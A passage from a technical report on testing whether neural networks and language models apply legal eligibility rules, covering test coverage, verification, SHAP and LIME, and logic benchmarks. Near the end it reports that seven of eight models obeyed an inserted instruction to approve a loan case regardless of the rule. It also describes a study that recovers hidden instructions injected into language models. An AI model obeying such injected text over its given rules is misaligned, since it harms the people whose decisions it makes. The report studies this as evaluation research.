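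The authors list several limits. Flipping verdicts, or groups of related facts, might be more realistic than flipping single factors at random. The experiment removed facts regardless of their importance, but in practice the missing facts should be the irrelevant ones. They also acknowledge that the expert structure would outperform the networks in accuracy, rationale and explanation. Anyone who has the complete structure could use it to decide the cases. The experiment is useful as a trial of the method, which would matter more when experts know parts of a rule but cannot write down all of it.

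### Choosing tests as software engineers do

Engineers who test aircraft software also face too many combinations to test every one. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, examined code from five airborne systems and found two logical expressions with 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 inputs at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years, according to one of the tutorial's exercises.

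Aviation guidance instead requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical software. The tests must make every condition and every decision both true and false at least once, and must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. This normally means finding two cases that differ only in that condition and lead to different decisions. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (Lee and Nam, 2025) still describes the criterion as mandatory for critical systems.

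For a rule in which n conditions must all hold, the criterion requires n + 1 tests. To show that a condition matters, the pair must include a case with the answer yes, which requires every condition to hold, and a case that fails only that condition. The complete set therefore has one case that satisfies every condition and n cases that each fail a different one. Single-failure probes follow the same pattern. The five issues of Article 6 need six tests instead of 32, and the eleven required factors of issue 5 need twelve instead of 2,048. A random probe set of 5,000 cases would probably miss about three of those twelve.

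Searching for such pairs can also reveal oddities in the rule. One factor in issue 5 records whether the applicant waived the right to defend themselves. In the published logic, the only condition that includes this factor depends entirely on whether the applicant tried to escape trial, so the factor never changes the result and no pair of cases can show an effect. The experts may have intended something different, and reporting the missing pair lets them check.

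For numerical limits, Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing just below the limit, at it and just above it. If a signal should switch on above an altitude of 2,500, tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy the coverage criterion but reveal little about where the signal switches on. Tests at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501 locate that point exactly. Applied to the pensioners' benefit, this means testing women aged 59, 60 and 61 and men aged 64, 65 and 66.

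For exclusive-or, any three of the four rows satisfy the criterion, but if the tester omits the row in which both inputs are true, a network that has learned an ordinary "or" also passes. Testing the benefit's distance condition therefore requires all four combinations of patient type and distance (near or far).

### Why n + 1 tests do not certify a network

Coverage works for programs because a programmer has written the conditions down. If the condition is "A and B and C", the likely mistakes are a missing condition or an "or" in place of an "and", and the n + 1 tests catch these. Engineers also use coverage to find untested code, which might do something nobody intended. In a network, every input passes through the same weights, so there is no untested branch to warn engineers of unintended behaviour.

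Six tests of the five issues cover six of the 32 rows in the truth table. For a program that joins the issues with "and", the results for the other 26 follow from the tested ones, because a negative case cannot become positive by failing another issue. A rule with this property is called monotone. If a network were known to be monotone, n + 1 tests would be enough to show that it applies a conjunction of n issues correctly. But training does not guarantee monotonicity. A network might correctly reject a case that fails only issue 2 and another that fails only issue 4, yet accept one that fails both.

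A tester who sees only a network's answers cannot rule out such errors without trying the rows where they might occur. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states more generally that, in the worst case, any reliable black-box method needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. The tester can instead accept some uncertainty and test a random sample, or use the network's weights.

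### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a network makes no errors on 5,000 independently drawn probe cases. If its true error rate on such cases is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁰. Setting the chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 0.0006

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.06%. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases tested. It does not depend on the size of the full table, so 5,000 cases give the same bound for a table of a million rows as for one of 4.3 billion.

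The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the sample. If the tester drew the sample evenly from all 2³² rows, an error rate of 0.06% would still allow 2.6 million wrong rows, and these could include every row that matters in practice. On the balanced probe set for issue 5, a network that ignored the right to an interpreter would have an error rate of about 0.024%, and so roughly a 30% chance of getting all 5,000 cases right.

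Hayhurst and colleagues warn, for a similar reason, that the statistical methods used to check the quality of physical devices do not carry over to software. Software faults are systematic, so the program fails every time a certain combination occurs, and a combination that is rare in the tests may be common in use.

Dividing the sample into groups makes the bound more useful. If the tester draws about 300 cases for each way of failing a single factor and the network makes no errors in a group, its error rate in that group is below 1% with 95% confidence. A network that ignored the interpreter would get all 300 cases in one group wrong. Error-free results from 100 networks are evidence about the training procedure on average, but they can't replace testing each group, because each network was tested on only its own 5,000 cases.

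### Proving a property for a whole region

Formal verification uses the network's weights to prove a statement about every input in a region. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which the tester specifies a set of inputs and a set of unacceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to show that none of those inputs produces an unacceptable output. The inputs can be continuous. For example, the tester could ask for a proof that the output stays below 0.5 for all women aged 0 to 59, whatever their capital, distance and other features.

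Many verifiers calculate bounds. They start with the lowest and highest values of each input, work out the range of every node in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. If the highest possible output is below 0.5, the proof is complete.

But the calculated range may be wider than the real one. Suppose two hidden nodes both pass on an input a that lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the difference between them. The output is always 0, but a verifier that treats the nodes separately calculates a range from −1 to 1, so it can't prove that the output stays below 0.6. The verifier can then split the region at a = 0.5. In each half, both nodes have a range of width 0.5, so their difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the proof succeeds. Repeated splitting, called branch and bound, can take very long because the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that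 is fast on every network.

By this report's count, 41 such statements would cover every possible applicant for the pensioners' benefit. Seventeen describe ways of being refused, such as being a man under 65 or having missed a particular pair of contributions, and allow any values for the other features. The other 24 describe the eligible applicants, divided by sex, type of patient and pattern of contributions. The proofs would therefore cover applicants who fail several conditions, whom the probe sets leave out.

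A network with 99.6% accuracy would fail at least one of these proofs, since a single wrong case is enough. The verifier may return a counterexample, an applicant whom the network misjudges. The tester can then try weaker statements, such as that no woman under 50 qualifies, to find out how far the error extends.

An annual competition shows how many problems verification tools can settle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A tool written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 over two months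 came second with 3,108.

One benchmark consists of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Three tools settled all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes each. Some of these originally took days, and others never finished. Bench-Capon's smallest network has fewer than 800 weights and biases, so its size should not be an obstacle, though its 64 inputs could slow the splitting.

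Another benchmark, for aircraft maintenance, includes "if-then" properties, which require the output to lie in a certain range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. The statements about the benefit have the same form. The 2026 competition also introduced a format for properties that compare two runs of the same network, and one new benchmark uses it to test monotonicity. For a rule like issue 5, the n + 1 tests would be enough if the network were proved monotonic.

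A verifier normally checks every value from 0 to 1, even for yes-or-no factors, so it might reject a network over an impossible case, such as one in which the factor for whether the applicant is a victim has the value 0.7. A benchmark built from logical formulas with up to 100 variables solves this by adding a second output that rules out any input other than 0 or 1.

Larger and more complicated networks remain difficult to verify. The benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the best tool settled only 38 of 60 deliberately hard problems with smaller image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues also counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their numbers, so a case very close to the cut-off can give a different result in practice. The organisers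 hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

For language models, the proofs cover much narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports certified results for attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Each result holds for a small neighbourhood around one of five sample inputs. A proof that such a model applies a legal rule correctly would have to cover the whole network and every way of describing a case in words.

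## Feature-importance methods applied to the same networks

A tester can write a probe set only for a condition that somebody has thought of, but feature-importance methods do not have this restriction. They score each feature by how much it affects the output, and the tester can then check whether the highest-scoring features are those the rule depends on. Bench-Capon tried an early version in 1993, and researchers have since applied modern methods to networks trained on the same benefit.

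### Bench-Capon's inverted network

Bench-Capon trained a network on the reversed training data, with the decision as the input and the 64 features as the outputs. He then entered the decision "eligible" and read off the outputs. Every feature ranged from 0 to 1, and he expected a value near 0.5 for any feature irrelevant to eligibility. The last column, calculated for this report, gives each feature's average among eligible applicants, assuming that all qualifying values are equally likely.

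| Feature | Output for "eligible" | Average among eligible applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.995 | 1 |
| Absence | 0.016 | 0 |
| Five contributions | 0.797 to 0.920 | 0.83 |
| Capital | 0.118 | 0.15 |
| Age | 0.779 | 0.81 |
| Noise feature 8 | 0.776 | 0.5 |
| Noise feature 16 | 0.720 | 0.5 |
| Sex (male = 1) | 0.354 | 0.5 |
| Patient type | 0.409 | 0.5 |
| Distance | 0.56 | 0.5 |

A network whose only input is the decision can do no better than return these averages, and most of the outputs for relevant features are close to them. But two noise features ranked above sex. Imperfect training is a likelier cause than the spurious correlation Bench-Capon suspected in the data, because chance would typically shift an average over 1,200 eligible cases by only about 0.01.

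The averages also explain why the method cannot detect an exclusive-or condition. About half of the eligible applicants are spouses of in-patients and live near the hospital, and the rest are spouses of out-patients and live far away. Patient type and distance therefore both average about 0.5, as they would if neither mattered. Bench-Capon recognised this, and added that even when the ranking identified the right features, it did not show which of them to combine or how.

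Bench-Capon trained the inverted network separately, so its outputs describe the data rather than the networks that decided the claims. Age scored 0.779 in the inverted network, even though two of his three original networks ignored it. *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij), however, describes the method as turning the trained network round. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the labels in the data from those that influence a trained model's output. Only information about the second kind helps to check a network's rationale.

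### What SHAP and LIME calculate

SHAP and LIME, two widely used modern methods, query the trained network itself. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a game-theory formula for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the players. In SHAP, the players are the features and the proceeds are the network's output.

To explain one case, SHAP keeps a set S of its features and fills in the others with values from background cases. The average output over these mixtures is v(S). Adding feature i to the set changes the average by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value of feature i is the weighted average of these changes:

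φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The weights count every order of adding the features equally. The values for all the features add up to the output for this case minus the average output for the background cases. With 64 features, the sum has 2⁶³ terms, so software estimates it from a sample. To summarise a network's behaviour, analysts usually average the magnitudes of these values over many cases.

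LIME creates many altered copies of a case and runs the network on them. It then fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the importance scores.

### The 2021 comparison

Steging and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to networks of the same three shapes as in the replication, trained on the same four kinds of data. For each network, they averaged SHAP values over 500 cases from a many-failure test set. LIME has no procedure for combining explanations, so they examined ten individual explanations for each of the 12 combinations of network and training data. The LIME explanations did not contradict the SHAP results.

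SHAP showed that networks trained on 2,400 many-failure cases had not learned the distance condition. Patient type was not among the 20 most important features, and distance scored about the same as the noise features. This result was useful because only 12 of the 64 features were relevant.

SHAP was less informative about age. Steging and colleagues did not list age among the neglected features, although the same networks did worse on the age-gender probe than a system that refuses everyone. The two tests use different kinds of cases. SHAP mixes values from different applicants, so many of its inputs fail several conditions. Age can affect the output for those inputs even if the network accepts almost anyone who fails on age alone.

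With 50,000 many-failure cases, patient type and distance both received high importance. Sex was the only relevant feature with a low score, but even a perfect network would give it a low average because it affects eligibility only between the ages of 60 and 64. The chart therefore looked like that of a network that had learned the rules. Yet the networks scored only 64.44% on the patient-distance probe, where a constant answer would score 50%. Steging and colleagues concluded that it is possible "to know what is important without knowing why".

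Interpreting an explanation of a single case also requires knowing the rule, because the scores alone don't show whether a low score is correct or a sign of a fault. One of the networks trained on 50,000 many-failure cases correctly accepted the 84-year-old woman described at the start of this report. SHAP and LIME both showed that her one missed contribution counted against her, and that sex, patient type and distance had little effect. The low score for sex was correct, because she was well past both age limits. The low scores for patient type and distance pointed to a fault, because she would have been ineligible if her husband had been an in-patient.

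Rijsbosch obtained similar results for the benefit. In a three-layer network trained on many-failure data, a noise feature had more influence than either distance or patient type. For the Dutch childcare benefit, however, the SHAP chart of a network trained on many-failure data suggested that the network used every relevant feature. The chart gave no clear sign of the low score on the nationality and residence probe, or of the average of only 69.21% for networks of this kind on the probe for daycare hours and hourly rate.

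After single-failure training, the chart was misleading in the opposite way. The number of daycare hours and whether the applicant worked seemed to have almost no influence, but the networks averaged about 95% on the probes for both conditions that use these features. This may be partly because the data also recorded how many hours the applicant worked, which was zero for anyone without a job, so a network could use that number instead of whether the applicant worked.

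### Why a rule and its reverse can have the same importance chart

A network can use the right features in the wrong way. In an example made up for this report, a means that the patient is an in-patient and b means that the hospital is at least 50 miles away. All four combinations of a and b are equally common, and the applicant meets the distance condition when exactly one of a and b is true.

Take an in-patient in a nearby hospital, so that a is true and b is false. The correct output is 1, and the average output over all cases is 0.5. Knowing only a leaves the average at 0.5, because the hospital is equally likely to be near or far. The same is true of knowing only b. The Shapley value of a is therefore

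½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25

By symmetry, b also gets 0.25. When the correct output is 0, both values are −0.25. A network that always gives the opposite answer has the same values with their signs reversed, so its mean absolute importance is also 0.25 for each feature. The table compares six networks.

| The network accepts when | Mean absolute importance of a | Mean absolute importance of b | Correct rows out of four |
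|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one is true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| both or neither are true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| at least one is true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 |
| both are true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| b is true | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| always | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first four networks have identical importance charts, although one is always right and another is always wrong. The chart shows that the last two networks ignore at least one of the features, which is how SHAP exposed the networks trained on little data. A four-row probe distinguishes all six networks. Showing the signs of the importance values would add little in the first two rows of the table, where every value is positive if the network accepts the case and negative if it refuses.

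Scores for pairs of features give more information. For two inputs, the interaction score is v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅), where v(∅) is the average output when neither value is known. In the example, the average size of the interaction score is 0.5 for exclusive-or and 0.25 for "and" and "or". But it is also 0.5 for the reverse of exclusive-or, so it still does not distinguish the right rule from its opposite.

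Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, tested feature-importance methods on models trained on known formulas, including an exclusive-or. For neural networks, one established interaction index identified interacting pairs of inputs with a precision of 0.948, but it did not show how they interacted. The interaction score is −0.25 both for an "or" rule with both inputs true, where either input is enough for a yes, and for an "and" rule with one input false, where the false input prevents the true one from having any effect.

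To distinguish such cases, Oh runs the model on four inputs: the case itself, the case with one feature replaced, a background case, and the background case with that one feature taken from the original. The four outputs form a small truth table for one feature against all the others. This method identified about three-quarters of each of the two kinds of case, whereas the signs and sizes of the interaction scores alone never distinguished them. Applying the same comparison to combined Shapley scores worked about equally well. The individual scores therefore contain information that is lost when a chart shows only their averages.

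### Finding features that nobody thought to probe

The strongest argument for importance methods is that they can reveal an unexpected influence. Steging and colleagues recall an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. Someone testing a definition of "wolf" probably wouldn't start with the snow. Similarly, a tester working from the six conditions of the benefit would have no reason to vary the noise feature that influenced Rijsbosch's network. After seeing that feature in the chart, the tester can vary it in applicants who meet every condition and check whether any decisions change.

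A high importance score is still only a reason to investigate. In a well-known example from 2019, an importance method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the researchers concluded that the classifier relied on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference in *Feature salience*, using 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so the watermark could not be used to tell cats from dogs. The third set had no watermarks.

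All five importance methods highlighted the watermark in test pictures, whichever set the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in that area's importance, while its role in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues also measured how reliably each network ranked dogs above cats, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Networks that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs scored 0.92 on pictures like those in their training set, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks from the second training set scored 0.89 on both tests. Changing how often the watermark appeared on each animal therefore revealed that the first networks relied on it, which the importance maps could not distinguish from the mere presence of a conspicuous mark.

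The experiment used image networks, and a table of applicants has nothing quite like a conspicuous mark. But networks can also use uninformative features in tables, for example to subtract noise from an informative one. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adjusts LIME, SHAP and similar methods to reduce the importance they assign to such features. The adjustment worked better than other methods on a synthetic image benchmark. It may be less suitable for checking a rationale, because a tester would want to know about any feature that changes the decision.

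### Tests against known rules

Several recent studies check importance scores against rules that the researchers chose. For *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand, so they knew what each network computed. Every method did well on a simple weighted sum. On networks that computed "and" and "or", the mean squared error was about 0.35 for KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, and 0.06 for LIME. Another way of estimating Shapley values had an error of 0.01, so much of KernelSHAP's error probably came from how it estimates Shapley values and not from how they are defined.

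Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network on a formula with three inputs, which it learned almost perfectly. They defined a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when that feature falls by one small step. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, KernelSHAP scored 0.601 and LIME 0.560. A method that uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, scored 0.980. But the comparison favours the gradient because the researchers defined importance as almost the same quantity. SHAP and LIME measure the effect of larger changes, which may matter more to someone checking a threshold.

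In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) expected both inputs of an exclusive-or to receive equal importance, since neither is useful without the other. They found that SHAP methods consistently gave one of them more importance when explaining decision trees and random forests. This was partly because some of the forests had not learned the rule perfectly. Uneven data can also make the importances unequal, even for a perfect exclusive-or. If one input is true in half the cases and the other in 80%, their mean absolute Shapley values are 0.34 and 0.16, by this report's calculation. Unequal importance therefore does not prove that a network has learned the rule badly.

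Even exact Shapley values can conflict with the logic of a decision. Suppose a network correctly accepts applicants only when a and b are both true, and all combinations of a and b are equally common in the background data. For an applicant with only a true, the Shapley value of a is +0.125, although a cannot affect the refusal as long as b is false. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes more serious conflicts in functions of up to four yes-or-no inputs, including some where a feature that plays no part in any minimal reason for the answer receives a nonzero score, while one that does play a part receives zero. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a different way of calculating the scores to avoid this. A defender of SHAP can reply that the +0.125 is correct as an average effect, since a makes acceptance more likely across the background cases, but this average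 does not explain why this applicant was refused.

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, tried to recover rules from five language models released in 2023 and 2024. Hidden instructions changed a model's style depending on the topic, for example making it write at length about uncommon but positive topics. The model also rated every topic on 11 features, such as how common or controversial it was, and SHAP ranked these features by their influence on the text. In 42% of the tests on GPT models and 33% of those on Llama models, the top-ranked feature was one that the hidden rule used.

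SHAP could not produce the rules themselves, so Sovrano used its scores to guide a program that searches for if-then rules. The program's first-ranked rule matched the hidden one exactly in 57% of tests, compared with 31% for an established rule-finding program. The program's lowest success rate, 40%, was on rules that applied when a topic's interdisciplinarity rating was 1, 3 or 5 but not 2 or 4. Such a rule has no single threshold, because raising the rating can switch the behaviour on or off.

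## Language models tested on generated logic problems

The networks in the earlier experiments received each case as a row of numbers. A language model, which is a much larger network trained on a great deal of text, receives each case in words. The tester can also state the rule in the same text. Truth tables and probe cases still work, but a wrong answer can have more causes.

### SimpleLogic

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They invented a class of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts about a person called Alice, some if-then rules and a query, and the answer is true if the query follows from the facts and rules. In an example made up for this report, Alice is happy and polite, and the rules are:

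- If happy and polite, then calm.
- If calm, then proud.
- If calm and rich, then famous.

"Alice is proud" is true and takes two steps to prove. "Alice is famous" is false, because nothing establishes that she is rich.

Forward chaining solves every such problem. It starts with the facts, adds the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all established, and repeats until nothing new appears. Each problem includes the if-then rules, so BERT has to learn only the procedure for applying them. Knowledge about people doesn't help, because the adjectives are chosen at random. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four rules per adjective, and takes at most six steps.

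Zhang and colleagues chose BERT's weights by hand to prove that it can represent this procedure. The first layer puts the text into a suitable form, and each later layer applies the rules once. BERT's twelve layers are enough for ten steps, and the hand-built version solved every problem that needed ten steps or fewer. The proof does not show that training will find such weights.

### Two ways of sampling the same problems

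SimpleLogic has more than 10³⁰⁰ possible problems, so the researchers had to sample them. Giving every problem an equal chance would not have worked, because over 99.99% of the sample would have had the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

- **Rule-priority sampling:** The program picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, and then works out the answer.
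- **Label-priority sampling:** The program first decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then picks facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

Either method can produce any problem in the class. The researchers used each method to generate 560,000 problems, divided equally by the number of steps needed, from zero to six, and trained a separate copy of BERT on each collection. The table shows percentage accuracy on new problems by number of steps.

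| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

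Each copy did well on the kind of problem it was trained on and much worse on the other. Forward chaining gives the right answer on both kinds, so neither copy had fully learned it. Training a new copy on a mixture of the two did not fix this. It scored at least 95.6% on the mixture, but only 55.2% at six steps on label-priority problems altered to allow more alternative proofs.

Bench-Capon made a similar comparison, and his networks did well on many-failure data but badly on single-failure data. He knew which conditions his networks had missed, while Zhang and colleagues had to find out what BERT was using instead of the procedure.

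### What BERT learned instead

A statistical feature is a property of a problem that is strongly correlated with the answer, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can make a query provable but never unprovable, so problems with more rules have the answer "true" more often. In the rule-priority collection, 49.9% of the problems with 38 rules had the answer "true", compared with 92.7% of those with 80. The strength of this correlation depends on the sampling method, so a network that relies on it will do worse when the method changes.

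To test whether BERT used the number of rules to predict answers, the researchers built a balanced version of the rule-priority collection. For each number of rules up to 80, they removed problems until half of the remaining answers were true. BERT trained on the original collection scored 95.5% on ordinary six-step problems but 88.3% on balanced ones. BERT trained on the balanced collection did better on every kind of six-step problem, including label-priority ones, where it scored 68.1% instead of 57.3%.

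Zhang and colleagues argue that the drop to 88.3% can only be explained by the model using the number of rules. This claim is a little too strong, because balancing removes mainly true problems with many rules, and the false ones that remain may be harder. The retraining result is better evidence, since removing the correlation from the training data improved performance on problems sampled in a different way. But 68.1% is far below 99%, so the number of rules explains only part of the failure.

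The researchers think that there are countless other features, some too complex for a person to describe, and that removing them all is not feasible. In the rule-priority collection, 90.8% of the problems with 15 facts were true. Among those that also had 58 rules of a certain average length, 99.1% were true. Balancing that one combination would have required generating at least 55 times as many problems.

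However, the copy of BERT trained on rule-priority problems scored at least 99.3% on label-priority problems of up to two steps, which it could not have done by counting rules alone. It had probably learned something close to forward chaining for short proofs and depended more on correlations for long ones.

### Why covering every case is not enough

BERT failed even though its training samples could have included any SimpleLogic problem. A general result that György, Lattimore and colleagues proved in *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) helps to explain this. Suppose two candidate rules disagree on a fraction p of randomly drawn cases. With fewer than 1/(2p) training cases, any learning method has at least a one in four chance of failing to identify the right rule, for at least one of the two. If the rules disagree on one case in 10,000, the method needs at least 5,000 cases to bring that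 chance below one in four, however simple the rules are. The sample may contain none of the cases on which the rules disagree, which is also why the distance condition was so hard to learn from many-failure data.

György and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Guy Van den Broeck, one of Zhang's co-authors, that a transformer whose starting weights solved a logic problem exactly could begin to make mistakes after further training. They blame the standard measure of error used in training, which does not directly count wrong answers.

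They conclude that developers should aim for correctness on every input instead of a high average. Training can sometimes produce a procedure that also works on problems much longer than those in the training data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) describes a later experiment in which a transformer learned to follow a chain of links through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. It trained on problems that needed at most four steps but solved every test problem, including those that needed up to eleven. The task is narrower than SimpleLogic, and, as the title indicates, the result depends on the training data.

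### Puzzles about lying witnesses

BERT had to be trained on SimpleLogic, but later language models can attempt a puzzle from instructions alone. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) tested seven such models, all from 2024, on puzzles about witnesses. Each prompt tells the model to trust a witness by default, but not if someone testifies that this witness is lying. In the simplest puzzle, Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying. The model must decide whether to believe that the train is late, and the correct answer is no.

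In a linear chain, each new witness accuses the previous one of lying. We solve it from the end. Nobody accuses the last witness, so we believe them and reject the witness they accuse. That removes the accusation against the witness before, so we believe that one, and the verdicts keep alternating back to the first witness. We believe the first witness if the number of witnesses is odd and reject them if it is even. The names and the statement about the train don't affect the answer.

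The researchers generated 2,500 prompts, with 100 wordings for each chain length from 1 to 25 witnesses. They drew the wordings from lists of 474 names and 90 statements. The answer is yes in 52% of the prompts.

In a branching puzzle, several chains of accusations lead to the first witness. Suppose Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice, and Dan accuses Charlie. Dan's testimony discredits Charlie's accusation, but nobody contradicts Bob, so Alice is not believed and the answer is no. The first witness is believed only if every chain of accusers has an even length. There are 508 ways to arrange up to 15 witnesses like this, and each was written in five wordings, for a total of 2,540 prompts. The answer is yes for only 8.85% of them, so a system that always answered no would score about 91%.

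The table shows the results, in per cent, for the six models that received the full sets. The two middle columns were calculated for this report from the published scores, after correcting for the paper's recall and precision columns, which appear to be swapped.

| Model | Linear | Branching | Branching, answer yes | Branching, answer no | Branching, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.4 | 74.6 | 56.4 | 76.3 | 83.4 |
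| GPT-4o | 72.3 | 51.8 | 94.7 | 47.6 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.6 | 46.5 | 80.4 | 43.2 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3 | 58.5 | 72.9 | 57.1 | 79.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.8 | 33.6 | 87.1 | 28.4 | 61.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3 | 86.8 | 78.7 | 87.6 | 89.7 |
| (always no) | 48 | 91.1 | 0 | 100 | 91.1 |

All six models scored lower on the branching puzzles than they would have by always answering "no", but their answers could still be informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised most puzzles of both kinds and had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.49, compared with 0 for a constant answer.

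Most of the models accepted the first witness's testimony too often. GPT-4o solved chains of two witnesses almost perfectly but did badly on chains with an even number of witnesses, four or more. Its responses often dismissed the accusers' testimony as unsupported, although the rule in the prompt was to believe any witness whom nobody accuses. In the puzzle with Bob, Charlie and Dan, it followed the longer chain through Charlie to Dan, ignored Bob and wrongly answered yes. When the same statements began with Dan, it answered correctly. Shuffling the statements raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 51.8% to 75.4%, although their order doesn't change the correct answer.

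OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved all 75 linear puzzles it received. To limit costs, the researchers gave it only 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong, and it scored 91.6% on these. By this report's calculation, the correct answer was yes for only 12 of them, so always answering no would have scored 95.4%. The model got all 12 right, along with 228 of the other 250, which gives a coefficient of 0.57.

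### What the puzzles can distinguish

Sometimes o1-preview noticed the odd-even pattern in the linear chains and used it to justify its answer. This reasoning is valid for linear chains, but a system that only counted witnesses would also score 100% on them without following any accusation. The branching puzzles would reveal such a system, which would score 50.8% on them by this report's count, because 295 of the 508 arrangements have an odd number of witnesses but only 45 have the answer yes.

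The branching set is easier than its size suggests. In 373 of the 508 arrangements, at least one person accuses the first witness directly and nobody contradicts that person, so that accusation alone determines the answer. A system that looked only for such an accuser and otherwise answered yes would score 82.3%. Many of the puzzles also contain several sound accusations, and a model needs to find only one, as with applicants who failed several conditions.

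A proper probe set would use the 45 arrangements whose answer is "yes" and the 75 in which exactly one chain has an odd length. In this set of 120, each "no" answer depends on just one chain, and a model that always answered "no" would score only 62.5%.

### Changing one fact in a prompt

More recent studies apply the same idea to eligibility rules and statutes. The tester writes a prompt containing a rule and a case, changes one fact that should reverse the decision, and checks whether the model's answer changes. In a second version, the tester changes something irrelevant, which should not affect the answer.

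In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, by changing facts that a rule depends on and by adding text that it doesn't depend on. In one case, a loan applicant has a credit score of 672 and the rule requires at least 680. Raising the score to 700 should turn a refusal into an approval. Adding a moving story about hardship, or a neutral passage of the same length, should not change the decision. Chun and Elkins ran each prompt 20 times.

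The models followed the changed fact in 82.2% of the tests. The rate was 97% to 100% in four financial and medical scenarios. Most failures came from two scenarios about students' grade appeals, which had pass rates of 44.1% and 55.3% and required the model to judge whether documents were good enough. People can disagree about whether a condition such as "adequate documentation" is met, so these failures don't necessarily show that the models ignored the rule. The emotional stories shifted the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points compared with the neutral passages, but seven of the eight models followed an inserted instruction to approve the case regardless.

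Changing the credit score from 672 to 700 tests whether a model uses the score, but a model with an effective limit of 690 would also pass. A tester would need scores such as 679 and 680 to locate the limit.

Writing a case in words makes it harder to change one condition alone. *PROSE* (2026) uses a language model to turn a description of a guilty defendant into one of an innocent defendant by changing a single element of the offence. If the defendant committed several acts, the change must apply to every act that would be enough for a conviction, because any remaining one would still justify a guilty verdict. The model is also told to replace any sentence that contradicts the new fact and not to add a separate defence such as necessity.

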